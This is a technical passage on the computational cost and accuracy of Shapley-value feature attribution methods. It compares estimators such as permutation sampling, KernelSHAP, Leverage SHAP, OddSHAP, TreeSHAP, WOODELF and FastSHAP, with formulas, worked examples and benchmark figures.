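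Permutation sampling can't take advantage of low-variance features in this way, because every order includes all the features. When Chen and colleagues added 100 features with no effect to a ten-feature diabetes dataset, most of the samplers converged more slowly. Each order then took 111 model calls instead of 11, and the extra calls provided no information about the original ten features.

*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) shows that if every feature gets $K$ samples, the expected squared error, averaged over the features, is the features' average variance divided by $K$. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that regression-based estimators follow much the same rule, with a different variance, once the number of sampled coalitions grows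 slightly faster than $n$.

### When to stop sampling

If we don't know the variance, we can start with a pilot run. We draw 100 orders, calculate the standard deviation of each feature's contributions, and put the largest one into the formula. If it is 0.15, a margin of 0.01 takes about 865 orders. We then run that many new orders and report the result with its standard errors. The calculation requires only a running sum and a running sum of squares for each feature, so it adds almost no computation.

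Alternatively, one can check the standard errors during the run and stop when the largest margin, $1.96\,s_i/\sqrt{K}$, falls below the target, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s contributions over the $K$ orders sampled so far. Easy predictions then take fewer model calls than difficult ones. But the run can stop too early if the contributions happen to vary little across the first orders. Setting a minimum number of orders reduces this risk, though sampling can still miss a sufficiently rare effect.

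Some researchers judge convergence by eye. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) plots how much the estimates change between consecutive checkpoints, and ends permutation sampling when the curve visibly flattens. This can be misleading because the changes get smaller much faster than the error does. Adding $h$ orders to an average of $K$ typically changes it by

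$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{h}{K(K+h)}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, 400 orders and a checkpoint every ten orders, the estimate typically changes by 0.0008 between checkpoints, while its standard error is 0.005. The curve looks flat even though the estimate is still likely to be off by about six times the last change. Wider checkpoint spacing makes the curve more informative, but the standard error is just as easy to calculate and doesn't depend on the spacing.

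### Why small attributions are the hardest to rank

Many users only look at which features rank highest. The accuracy needed for this depends on the gaps between the attributions. If two features' contributions are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 0.1, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. The table shows how many feature orders must be sampled to reduce the chance of ranking the two features wrongly to 2.5%.

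| Gap between the two attributions | Orders | Calls for 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31 | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 768 | 39,000 |
| 0.001 | 76,800 | 3.9 million |

The largest attributions are often far apart, so a short run can rank them correctly. Small ones tend to cluster near zero, which makes them harder to rank. Their estimates aren't always less noisy, because an attribution can be small when large positive and negative contributions cancel out. Features that the model ignores are an exception, since their contribution is exactly zero in every order under baseline or marginal values.

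No number of sampled orders can resolve an exact tie. Features 2 and 3 in the worked example both have an attribution of 0.5, but in each order, whichever comes later gets 1 and the other gets 0. With an odd number of orders, one of them is always ahead by chance.

An estimator with a low average error isn't necessarily good at finding the most important features. In experiments by Kolpaczki and colleagues, performance on one task didn't reliably carry over to the other. They argue that users who only want the top $k$ features should focus sampling on features near the boundary between the top $k$ and the rest, because they don't need precise values for clearly unimportant features.

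*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests for whether a ranking is stable. One procedure starts with the highest-ranked feature and tests whether its true attribution exceeds those of all the features below it. If the test passes, the procedure moves to the second feature, and it stops at the first rank that fails. With a 10% error rate, all the verified ranks are correct with at least 90% probability. The test assumes independent estimates, which permutation sampling doesn't provide, but Goldwasser and Hooker report that it was valid and somewhat conservative in their experiments.

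They warn that sampling until this test succeeds invalidates its error rate, because each additional look at the data is another opportunity for a significant result to occur by chance. With a 5% test and ten evenly spaced looks, the chance of a false positive is about 19%.

Two algorithms, SPRT-SHAP and StableSHAP, avoid the problem. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test designed for checking the data repeatedly. After each batch of samples, it compares how well the data fit the observed ranking with how well they fit the alternative, and it stops when the ratio of the two passes a preset threshold. StableSHAP calculates how many more samples it needs to separate the pairs of features whose order is still unclear. Neither algorithm can usefully limit the number of samples in advance, because the gaps between the features' Shapley values are unknown and may be zero. A user therefore also needs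 a maximum number of samples and a way to report ties.

Recent measurements show that feature rankings can change considerably between runs. In one example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, a model rejects a loan application with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second run on the same model and applicant ranks savings, checking account status and credit history as the top three. The distance between two sets of attributions can be small even when their top features differ, so a check based only on that distance can miss this instability.

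But in most of these experiments, the differences between KernelSHAP runs came from the background rows, not from sampling too few coalitions. The researchers drew 100 new background rows for each run and let KernelSHAP evaluate up to 1,024 coalitions. That limit covered every coalition in three of the four datasets, which had only eight or ten features. KernelSHAP left most coalitions unevaluated only on the German credit data, which has 16 features. Even with these settings, one run over 9,000 inputs took about 24 hours on a single GPU.

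*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares this noise with the effect of retraining the model. Across repeated KernelSHAP runs, the ranking was unstable for 11% of 435 feature pairs with 50 background rows and for 4% with 200 rows. Across 20 separately trained neural networks, it was unstable for 87% of the pairs. An auditor examining one model can ignore the last figure, but a scientist who wants to know which features matter in the data would learn more from explaining several retrained models than from using the same number of calls to explain one more precisely.

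## How much do better sampling methods save?

Permutation sampling uses each coalition's value for at most two features, the one that just joined and the one that joins next. Newer methods use each evaluated coalition for all $n$ features and choose more carefully which coalitions to evaluate. In a 2026 benchmark, the best general method would match the accuracy of permutation sampling with about a tenth of the evaluations or fewer.

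### KernelSHAP: one regression for all the features

KernelSHAP treats the problem as a regression. Give each feature a fixed number of points, $\phi_i$, and predict a coalition's value by adding its members' points to $v(\emptyset)$. The Shapley values are the points that minimise the weighted squared error of these predictions,

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(s) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

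provided the points add up to $f(x) - v(\emptyset)$. Musco and Witter trace this result to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With four features, a coalition of one or three features has a weight of 1/12 and a coalition of two has 1/24.

In the worked example, with the model $2x_1 + x_2x_3$ and the baseline (0, 0, 0), all six coalitions in the sum have a weight of 1/6. Adding up the Shapley values (2, 0.5, 0.5) of each coalition's members gives the exact values of {1} and {2, 3} and is off by 0.5 for each of the other four. Any other three numbers that add up to 3 give a larger total squared error.

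Minimising the full sum requires all $2^n$ coalition values, so KernelSHAP evaluates a random sample of $m$ coalitions and solves the regression on only those. It draws each coalition with probability proportional to its weight, so the sampled regression needs no further weighting. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a precursor to the KernelSHAP paper, compared this kind of regression with averaging over orderings. The regression was much more accurate for a decision tree over 10 features and for one that used only 3 of 100 features. Averaging worked well for small or nearly linear models.

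The SHAP library evaluates up to $2n + 2048$ coalitions by default, which covers every coalition when there are 11 features or fewer. With 50 features, the limit is 2,148 coalitions, which take about 215,000 model calls with 100 background rows, or three and a half minutes at one millisecond per call. The limit hardly grows with the number of features, so the number of coalitions per feature falls from 104 with 20 features to 22 with 100 and only 4 with 1,000. Attributions for models with many features are therefore likely to be much noisier at the default setting.

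### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Paired sampling is the most valuable improvement to KernelSHAP and one of the simplest. Whenever the sample includes a coalition $S$, it also includes the complement $\bar S$, the set of all other features. In Musco and Witter's experiments on sample size, pairing reduced the squared error of their regression estimator by a factor of about four or more in every setting. Squared error is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so this is equivalent to having about four times the sampling budget or more.

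Researchers used paired sampling for years without a general explanation of why it worked so well. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, provide one by splitting the value function into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(\bar S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(\bar S)}{2}.$$

Swapping a coalition for its complement reverses the sign of the value function's odd part and leaves its even part unchanged. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values.

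By the Shapley formula, the even part, in which a coalition and its complement have the same value, adds zero to every feature's attribution. Each coalition $S$ without feature $i$ can be paired with the coalition $T$ of all features outside $S$ other than $i$, and the formula gives both the same weight. The complement of $S \cup \{i\}$ is $T$, and the complement of $T \cup \{i\}$ is $S$. In the even part, adding $i$ to $T$ therefore changes the value by the same amount as adding it to $S$, but with the opposite sign, so the two contributions cancel.

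Pairing keeps the even part from disturbing the regression. Let $r(S)$ be the error in predicting $v(S)$, and split it into odd and even parts in the same way. For a pair,

$$r(S)^2 + r(\bar S)^2 = 2\,r_{\text{odd}}(S)^2 + 2\,r_{\text{even}}(S)^2.$$

The regression therefore separates into two independent problems, and only the odd one affects the attributions. When a coalition is sampled without its complement, the squared error also contains the product of $r_{\text{odd}}$ and $r_{\text{even}}$, so the even part adds noise to the attributions.

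In the worked example, evaluating two complete pairs, {2} with {1, 3} and {3} with {1, 2}, gives exactly (2, 0.5, 0.5). Evaluating {1}, {2}, {3} and {2, 3}, which are also four coalitions but include only one complete pair, gives (2.2, 0.4, 0.4).

The pairs give the exact answer here because the model has no interactions among three or more features. Consider the product $x_2x_3$, which adds 1 when both features are present. This equals $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for each present feature, minus $\tfrac{1}{2}$ when exactly one is present. If exactly one is present in $S$, exactly one is present in $\bar S$ too, so the subtracted term is the same for both and has no effect on the attributions. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved more generally that, for any value function, KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives the same attributions as a regression that also includes a term for every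 pair of features, provided there are enough samples to fit those terms.

The same trick works for permutation sampling, where it means using each order and its reverse. In the example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives (2, 0, 1) and the order 3, 2, 1 gives (2, 1, 0), which average to the exact attributions.

Paired sampling isn't guaranteed to help, because two evaluations provide only one observation of the odd part. But when Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues turned it off in their estimator, the error increased on every dataset they tested.

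### Leverage SHAP and what its guarantee covers

Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP changes how likely KernelSHAP is to draw each coalition. It first picks a size between 1 and $n-1$, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. A coalition's probability of being drawn is then proportional to its leverage score, which measures how much it can influence KernelSHAP's regression. With 50 features, 23% of KernelSHAP's draws have size 1 or 49, compared with 4% for Leverage SHAP. There are only 100 coalitions of those two sizes, so 2,000 KernelSHAP draws would include each one between four and five times on average.

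Leverage SHAP also uses paired sampling and never draws the same coalition twice. The SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP similarly uses pairs and evaluates all the coalitions of a given size when the budget allows.

Musco and Witter prove that if the number of evaluations is of the order of

$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\epsilon\,\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted squared error of the fitted points is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the smallest possible. For fixed $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, the budget grows like $n\log n$. Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies it by about 300. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so it describes how the budget grows but can't tell a user what budget to choose.

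It also guarantees something other than accurate attributions. The regression tries to predict coalition values, and when features interact, even the exact Shapley values predict them imperfectly. For any points with the correct total, the weighted squared error equals

$$\text{smallest possible error} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2.$$

In the worked example, the smallest possible error is 1/6. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee allows an extra 1/60, so the squared errors of the three attributions can add up to 0.05. Feature 2 could then be off by 0.18, although its attribution is only 0.5. The guarantee limits the attribution errors less tightly when interactions are stronger, which is why $\gamma$ appears in the bound given earlier.

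Across eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had on average about half the squared error of the library's KernelSHAP, roughly the same reduction as doubling the number of evaluations. On the Communities and Crime data, with ten evaluations per feature, the mean squared error relative to the size of the attributions was 11.8% for basic KernelSHAP, 2.3% for the library's version and 1.4% for Leverage SHAP. Most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP therefore came from refinements already in the library's version.

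KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee when Musco and Witter first submitted their paper. They report that a 2025 paper by Tyler Chen and colleagues, *A unified framework for provably efficient algorithms to estimate Shapley values*, has since provided one. The error rule from Liu and colleagues in the previous section becomes reliable at a budget on the order of $n\log^2 n$ for Leverage SHAP and $n\log^4 n$ for KernelSHAP. Smaller budgets may also be enough, so the difference doesn't prove that KernelSHAP needs more evaluations.

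### Fitting a better approximation of the value function

KernelSHAP approximates the value function by a sum with one term per feature. The remaining error comes from whatever this sum can't represent, so a more flexible approximation should give better attributions from the same evaluations. Any function whose Shapley values are easy to compute can serve as the approximation, which is called a surrogate for $v$. Unlike the surrogates in the section on data, it takes as input only which features are present, not their values.

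A surrogate's Shapley values are wrong if the surrogate is wrong, and more evaluations may not fix this. A tree model, for example, may never match the value function exactly. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, correct the error using additivity. For any surrogate $g$,

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v - g).$$

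Their method, RegressionMSR, computes the first term exactly and estimates the second by sampling. Suppose the surrogate in the worked example is $2x_1$, which misses the product $x_2x_3$. Its attributions are (2, 0, 0). The difference $v - g$ is the missing product, whose attributions are (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the two sets add up to the correct attributions, (2, 0.5, 0.5). Sampling noise affects only the second term, so it shrinks as the surrogate improves.

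The sampling step, maximum sample reuse (MSR), estimates a feature's attribution as a weighted average of the values of coalitions that include the feature minus a weighted average of the values of those that don't. Every evaluation contributes to every feature's estimate, but MSR alone is very noisy because it subtracts averages over different coalitions instead of measuring how a coalition's value changes when one feature joins. Its variance depends on the size of the coalition values, which are usually much larger than the marginal contributions. Reusing coalitions therefore doesn't save anything unless a regression or a surrogate first accounts for most of the variation.

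The unbiased version of KernelSHAP in *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) is equivalent to MSR and has the same weakness. Musco and Witter note that it is less accurate than ordinary KernelSHAP. Its advantage is a built-in stopping rule. It updates the standard errors after every draw and stops when the largest is small enough relative to the gap between the highest and lowest attributions.

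RegressionMSR usually fits its surrogate with XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. A tree model fits its training data closely, so its errors on the coalitions in that data understate its errors on others. To avoid this problem, Witter and colleagues divide the sample into ten parts. They train a surrogate on nine parts, estimate the correction from the tenth, and repeat this for each part. The resulting estimate is unbiased. Training a single surrogate on the whole sample instead is 2.6 to 9.9 times faster but typically gives 1.8 times the error.

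With 40 evaluations per feature, the average squared error over eight datasets was 11 times lower than for permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than for the library's KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than for Leverage SHAP. These averages depend heavily on a few datasets. The error was 31 times lower than for Leverage SHAP on the census data but only about 10% lower on a synthetic dataset with independent features, and it was higher on house prices. With few evaluations, the trees have too little data to learn from, and KernelSHAP is more accurate.

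PolySHAP uses a polynomial as the surrogate, with terms for single features and for products of features. A product counts only when all its features are present, and PolySHAP divides its coefficient equally among them. In the worked example, it would find the terms $2x_1$ and $x_2x_3$ and return (2, 0.5, 0.5). Unlike a tree surrogate, the polynomial needs no correction. The attributions become exact once the sample contains every coalition, whichever products the user includes.

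PolySHAP is hard to use with many features because of the number of terms. Under paired sampling, adding products of two features doesn't change the attributions, so the benefits start with products of three. A model with 100 features has 161,700 products of three, and PolySHAP needs more evaluations than terms. The time to solve the regression is proportional to the number of evaluations times the square of the number of terms. In tests on 15 value functions, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco found that products of three gave the best results on several datasets with up to 30 features. With 60 or more features, they could include only a small fraction of these products, and the improvement was modest.

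OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues built on their result about the odd part, includes only the products that seem to matter:

1. Draw coalitions in complementary pairs and evaluate them.
2. Fit a tree model to the results and use it to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features. This step uses ProxySPEX, a method for detecting interactions.
3. Fit a regression with one term per feature plus the selected interactions, limiting the total to one term for every ten evaluations.

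OddSHAP's polynomial terms have a different form from PolySHAP's. Each is either purely odd or purely even, so OddSHAP can discard the even ones. With 10,000 evaluations, including the selected interactions reduced the squared error by a factor of at least 6 on every dataset tested, and by a factor of 62 on one, compared with the same regression without them. Adding too many interactions made the results worse because the regression began to fit noise. The number of terms grows with the budget, so regression time grows with the cube of the budget. Ten times as many evaluations would take about a thousand times as long to process, and the researchers recommend a fixed limit on the number of interactions for large budgets.

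### How the estimators compare

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues tested these estimators on eight value functions, explaining 30 predictions for each. The table shows the mean squared error for four of them, with about 100 evaluations per feature for the two larger datasets and somewhat fewer for Cancer.

| | Film reviews (14 features) | Cancer (30) | Synthetic (60) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
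| Evaluations | 1,440 | 2,281 | 5,521 | 11,126 |
| Unit of error | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| Permutation sampling | 620 | 110 | 140 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 77 | 32 | 25 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 31 | 300 | 76 | 0.56 |
| PolySHAP, products of up to three | 80 | 40 | – | – |
| OddSHAP | 46 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight. On the Crime data, its squared error after 11,126 evaluations was about 21 times lower than that of permutation sampling, which would therefore need about 230,000 evaluations to match it. Each evaluation of a tabular model averaged the model's output over 50 background rows, so at one millisecond per model call, permutation sampling would take about 3.2 hours and OddSHAP about 9 minutes, not counting OddSHAP's own calculations.

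This comparison is somewhat unfair to permutation sampling, which can use one row per order instead of averaging over all 50. If using one row tripled the variance, as it did for feature 2 in the worked example, permutation sampling would need about 690,000 model calls, compared with 556,000 for OddSHAP. Regression methods can also work with noisy coalition values, so the benchmark doesn't show which approach needs fewer model calls when the value function is an average over data.

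Other estimators did better than OddSHAP in some cases. RegressionMSR had the lowest error on the film reviews and on an image classifier, and PolySHAP had the lowest on a house-price dataset with 15 features. On the Cancer data, FFD-RD's error was 0.64 in the table's units, about a seventh of OddSHAP's. FFD-RD evaluates a fixed pattern of coalitions and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. It works well for most of the tree models in the benchmark, but on the film reviews, where the model is a neural network, its error was 1,600, worse than permutation sampling. The number of coalitions it evaluates also grows with the square of the number of features.

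OddSHAP skips the regression when it has fewer than ten evaluations per feature. It then returns the tree model's attributions, which are about as accurate as those of RegressionMSR or Leverage SHAP. The SHAP library's default budget is below ten evaluations per feature for models with more than 256 features.

Liu and colleagues have since proposed EASE, an estimator that also adapts the sampling probabilities to the model. It uses a fifth of the budget on a pilot sample to find the coalition sizes where its surrogate's errors affect the attributions most, then samples those sizes more often. On six real benchmarks, EASE had the lowest error across most of the budget range. The comparison included RegressionMSR and PolySHAP but not OddSHAP, so it doesn't show which of the two newest methods, EASE or OddSHAP, is better.

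### Choosing coalitions one at a time

When a single evaluation takes minutes or hours, for example because it involves retraining a model, it can be worth spending considerable time deciding which coalition to evaluate next. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of every coalition and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The Gaussian process assumes that coalitions with similar members have similar values, and it learns from the data how much each feature matters for this similarity.

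ShaplEIG starts with $n+1$ random coalitions. It then repeatedly calculates which coalition would most reduce the uncertainty about the attributions if evaluated next, evaluates it and updates its model. Attributions are weighted sums of coalition values, so the expected reduction has an exact formula. Choosing the coalition with the most uncertain value often did worse than choosing at random, because that value may have little influence on the attributions.

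Rundel and colleagues tested ShaplEIG on 15 tasks with 8 to 101 players, using at most 512 evaluations. In nine tasks, the value function measured a learning algorithm's performance, and the other six were explanations of individual predictions. ShaplEIG was at least as accurate as KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP, permutation sampling and RegressionMSR at nearly every budget, and often much more accurate. The tests did not include OddSHAP.

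ShaplEIG is slow between evaluations. Updating its Gaussian process took up to about two minutes per step with up to 16 players, and up to about 25 minutes with around 100, although the method skipped the full update at most steps on the larger tasks. A model that needs one millisecond per call could run 120,000 times in two minutes, so for such a model, evaluating more coalitions with a simpler method is far better. ShaplEIG makes sense when evaluating a coalition takes at least as long as choosing it, or costs a significant amount of money.

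### The data requirement remains

All these estimators take the value function as given, so they reduce the number of evaluations but not the amount of data needed. Musco and Witter state that they study estimation for a fixed $v$, and PolySHAP works the same way for baseline, marginal and conditional values. The true attributions in the Crime benchmark are based on 50 chosen background rows, so OddSHAP's error of 0.13 measures its distance from those attributions and excludes the error from using only 50 rows.

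## Can the cost be avoided through the model's structure or paid in advance?

For linear models and tree ensembles, a user with access to the model's internals can compute exact marginal attributions without going through the coalitions. For other models, a user can train a network that outputs attributions in a single pass. This reduces total computation after enough explanations, but the network's attributions are less accurate than those from a long sampling run, and training it takes more data.

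### Linear models

Let the model be $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_nx_n$, and let $\mu_i$ be the average of feature $i$ over the background rows. Adding feature $i$ to any coalition replaces $\mu_i$ with $x_i$ and leaves every other term alone. The marginal contribution is therefore the same in every order, and

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i).$$

The formula also needs less data, because it uses only the $n$ averages. A bank could publish these averages with the model's coefficients and let others compute attributions without releasing any customer records.

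Conditional Shapley values are harder to compute. Chen and colleagues describe a method for linear models with Gaussian features, in which each attribution is a linear function of the input. Its coefficients are sums over exponentially many coalitions, but they don't depend on the input, so the user can estimate them once by sampling and reuse them for every later explanation.

### How TreeSHAP avoids the coalitions

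A decision tree sends an input through a series of splits, such as "is age below 55?", to a leaf that stores a number. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. Because Shapley values are additive, we can compute the attributions for each leaf separately and add them up.

The interventional version of TreeSHAP computes marginal values. It compares the explained input with one background row at a time. For each feature on the path to a leaf, there are four possibilities:

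- Both values pass the path's splits on that feature, so the feature makes no difference.
- Only the explained input's value passes, so the feature has to be present.
- Only the background row's value passes, so the feature has to be absent.
- Neither passes, so no coalition leads to this leaf.

Suppose $p$ features have to be present, $q$ have to be absent, and the leaf stores $w$. As features join in a random order, one of the $p$ features adds $w$ if it is the last of them to join and none of the $q$ has joined yet. One of the $q$ features subtracts $w$ if it is the first of them to join and all of the $p$ already have. Counting the orders gives

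$$\phi_i = \frac{w}{p\binom{p+q}{p}} \quad\text{or}\quad \phi_i = \frac{-w}{q\binom{p+q}{q}}.$$

Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, illustrate this with a leaf with value 4 that requires age below 55, sugar of at least 75 and cholesterol below 210. The explained person has the values 35, 60 and 200, and the background row has 60, 80 and 180. The leaf is therefore reached only when age is present and sugar is absent, while cholesterol passes either way. With $p = q = 1$, the leaf adds 2 to age's attribution and subtracts 2 from sugar's.

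The time to compute one explanation is proportional to $TLDB$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ is the maximum number of leaves per tree, $D$ is the maximum depth and $B$ is the number of background rows. With 100 trees of 64 leaves, a depth of 6 and 100 background rows, that is about 3.8 million simple steps, whether the model has 20 features or 2,000.

### Running without the training data

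*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the first version, which is path-dependent. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the training-row counts stored in the tree.

Doing this separately for every coalition would take time proportional to $TL2^n$. Lundberg and colleagues instead send all the coalitions down the tree together and record, for each coalition size, the share that reaches each branch. Tracking size is enough because a coalition's Shapley weight depends only on its size. This makes the time proportional to $TLD^2$, and they report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

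Someone with only the model file can run this version, because the file contains a summary of the training data. But the summary is incomplete, and the attributions measure a different quantity. In the worked example's product $x_2x_3$, both features equal 1 in the explained input. Among 100 training rows, $(x_2, x_3)$ is (0, 0) in 40 rows, (1, 1) in 40, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in 10 each. A tree can compute the product by splitting on either feature first.

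| Attribution | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on feature 2 first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on feature 3 first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Marginal, either tree | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the first tree, only rows with $x_2 = 1$ reach the split on feature 3, and 80% of them have $x_3 = 1$. The algorithm therefore gives $v(\{2\})$ its conditional value, 0.8. But the split on feature 2 is at the top, where the counts cover all the rows, so $v(\{3\})$ gets its marginal value, 0.5. The attributions mix the conditional and marginal definitions, and the mix depends on the order of the splits, although both trees return the same prediction for every input.

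*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) acknowledges that this version can explain equivalent trees differently, but reports that it remains the most widely used because it is fast. It also allows comparison only with the whole training set, while a method that uses background rows lets the user choose another population.

### Recent speed-ups

Quadrature-TreeSHAP speeds up the path-dependent version by replacing the sum over coalition sizes with an average over probabilities. If every other feature is present independently with probability $p$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is its expected marginal contribution averaged over all $p$ from 0 to 1. For feature 2 in the product $x_2x_3$ with an all-zero baseline, the expected contribution is $p$, and its average is 0.5, as before. For a tree, the expected contribution is a polynomial in $p$, and Wettenstein and colleagues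 found that evaluating it at eight fixed points gives the average to machine precision.

On 12 XGBoost models, this was 1.06 to 10.6 times faster than TreeSHAP on a CPU and 1.8 to 7 times faster than the existing GPU method. Explaining 1,000 predictions of a 10,000-tree image classifier took 5.6 seconds instead of 52. It also avoids the rounding errors that made the original algorithm unreliable at depths beyond 32. Some models do have trees that deep, such as the text classifiers tested in *QuadraSHAP* (2026), whose trees had up to 100 levels. TreeSHAP took between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per prediction on those classifiers.

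The improvements to the interventional version are far larger. A background row affects a leaf's attributions only through which splits on the leaf's path it passes. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, therefore counts the rows with each pattern of passed and failed splits once, then ignores the individual rows. A path with six splits has 64 possible patterns. The running time grows with the number of background rows plus the number of predictions, instead of with their product. Nadel and Wettenstein compared methods on network-intrusion data with about 3 million predictions to explain, 4.9 million background rows and 127 features.

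| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| SHAP library (2020 algorithm) | 8 years (estimated) |
| GPUTreeSHAP (2022) | 3 months (estimated) |
| PLTreeSHAP (2023) | 44 minutes |
| WOODELF on a CPU | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF on a GPU | 16 seconds |

For tree ensembles, this largely removes the tradeoff between using enough data and limiting computation. A user can average over the entire training set, which makes the sampling error from the background rows negligible. However, Nadel and Wettenstein report that the SHAP library used only the first 100 rows of a larger background without warning, which leaves a standard error of a tenth of the spread.

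WOODELF's preparation time grows as $3^D$, where $D is the tree depth, so the method becomes impractical beyond a depth of about 12. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this factor to $2^D$. It was 33 times faster at depth 12 and 162 times faster at depth 15, and it ran at depths of up to 21 on a machine with 50 GB of memory.

### Neural networks and other models

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact algorithms for a few other model types, including Gaussian processes and some graph neural networks. For ordinary neural networks, the structure gives only approximations. The best known, DeepSHAP, compares the network's activations on the input with those on a baseline and passes the difference back through the network, dividing it at each layer. Its running time is roughly proportional to the size of the network times the number of background rows.

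DeepSHAP is not exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as exact. A single ReLU neuron, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, provides a counterexample. Let $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The coalitions $\emptyset$, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1, 2\}$ have values 0, 1, 0 and 2, so the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. DeepSHAP's standard rule divides the output of 2 in proportion to the terms $2x_1$ and $x_2$, which gives 1.33 and 0.67. Chen and colleagues class the method as biased but useful in practice.

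Some users train a tree ensemble to imitate a black-box model and then apply TreeSHAP to the copy. The attributions are exact for the copy but wrong for the original wherever the two models behave differently. Training the copy also requires a set of realistic inputs.

### Training a network to explain

An amortised explainer learns to output the attributions directly. The obvious way to train one would be to compute accurate Shapley values for thousands of inputs and use them as examples, but that would cost as much as the explainer is meant to save. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2022), in *FastSHAP*, avoid this by training the network on KernelSHAP's regression. For one model output, the loss is

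$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $v_x$ is the value function for input $x$, the coalitions $S$ follow KernelSHAP's distribution, and $\phi_i(x;\theta)$ is the attribution that a network with weights $\theta$ outputs for feature $i$. KernelSHAP solves this problem afresh for every input. FastSHAP solves it once, on average over all inputs:

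1. Draw an input from the training data, along with 32 to 64 coalitions in complementary pairs.
2. Run the network to get $n$ attributions.
3. Spread any shortfall evenly so that the attributions sum to $f(x) - v_x(\emptyset)$.
4. Compare the attributions' sum over each coalition with that coalition's value, and adjust the weights to reduce the squared error.

A few dozen coalitions may be far too few to explain one input accurately, but the network also learns from similar inputs. If its attributions sum to less than the required total, spreading the shortfall equally across the features never increases the total squared error. In the worked example, where the true attributions are (2, 0.5, 0.5), suppose the network outputs (1.7, 0.6, 0.4). The sum is 0.3 too low, so the correction adds 0.1 to each, giving (1.8, 0.7, 0.5). The total squared error falls from 0.11 to 0.08, although feature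 2's attribution is now further from its true value.

FastSHAP works with any value function, but one that averages over background rows would make training slow. With 20,000 training inputs, 32 coalitions per input, 100 rows and one millisecond per call, each pass would take about 18 hours. Jethani and colleagues therefore use a surrogate for the conditional expectation by default. The surrogate needs only one call per coalition, so a pass would take 11 minutes at the same speed, but the user has to train the surrogate first.

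Both networks need a sizeable set of real inputs but not the true outcomes, because the model supplies the predictions. In a test on photographs, FastSHAP still outperformed most of the other methods when trained on a quarter of the 9,469 images. Once trained, the explainer needs no background rows, so a company could give it to users who never see the data, although a doubly black-box user can't build one.

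### Measured speed and accuracy

On tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, Jethani and colleagues measured how many coalitions other estimators had to evaluate to match FastSHAP's accuracy. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000. Permutation sampling needed 300 to 1,000, or 200 to 500 when each order was paired with its reverse. If each coalition value averages over 100 background rows, even 200 evaluations take about 20,000 model calls. FastSHAP replaces these with one pass through its explainer.

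FastSHAP is also much faster for images, explaining 1,000 photographs in 2.4 seconds, compared with nearly ten hours for KernelSHAP with the same kind of surrogate. The true attributions were unknown, so Jethani and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of each image, or kept only those parts, and checked whether the classification changed. FastSHAP did best in the removal test and second best in the other, but these tests assess only the ranking of the parts, not their attribution values.

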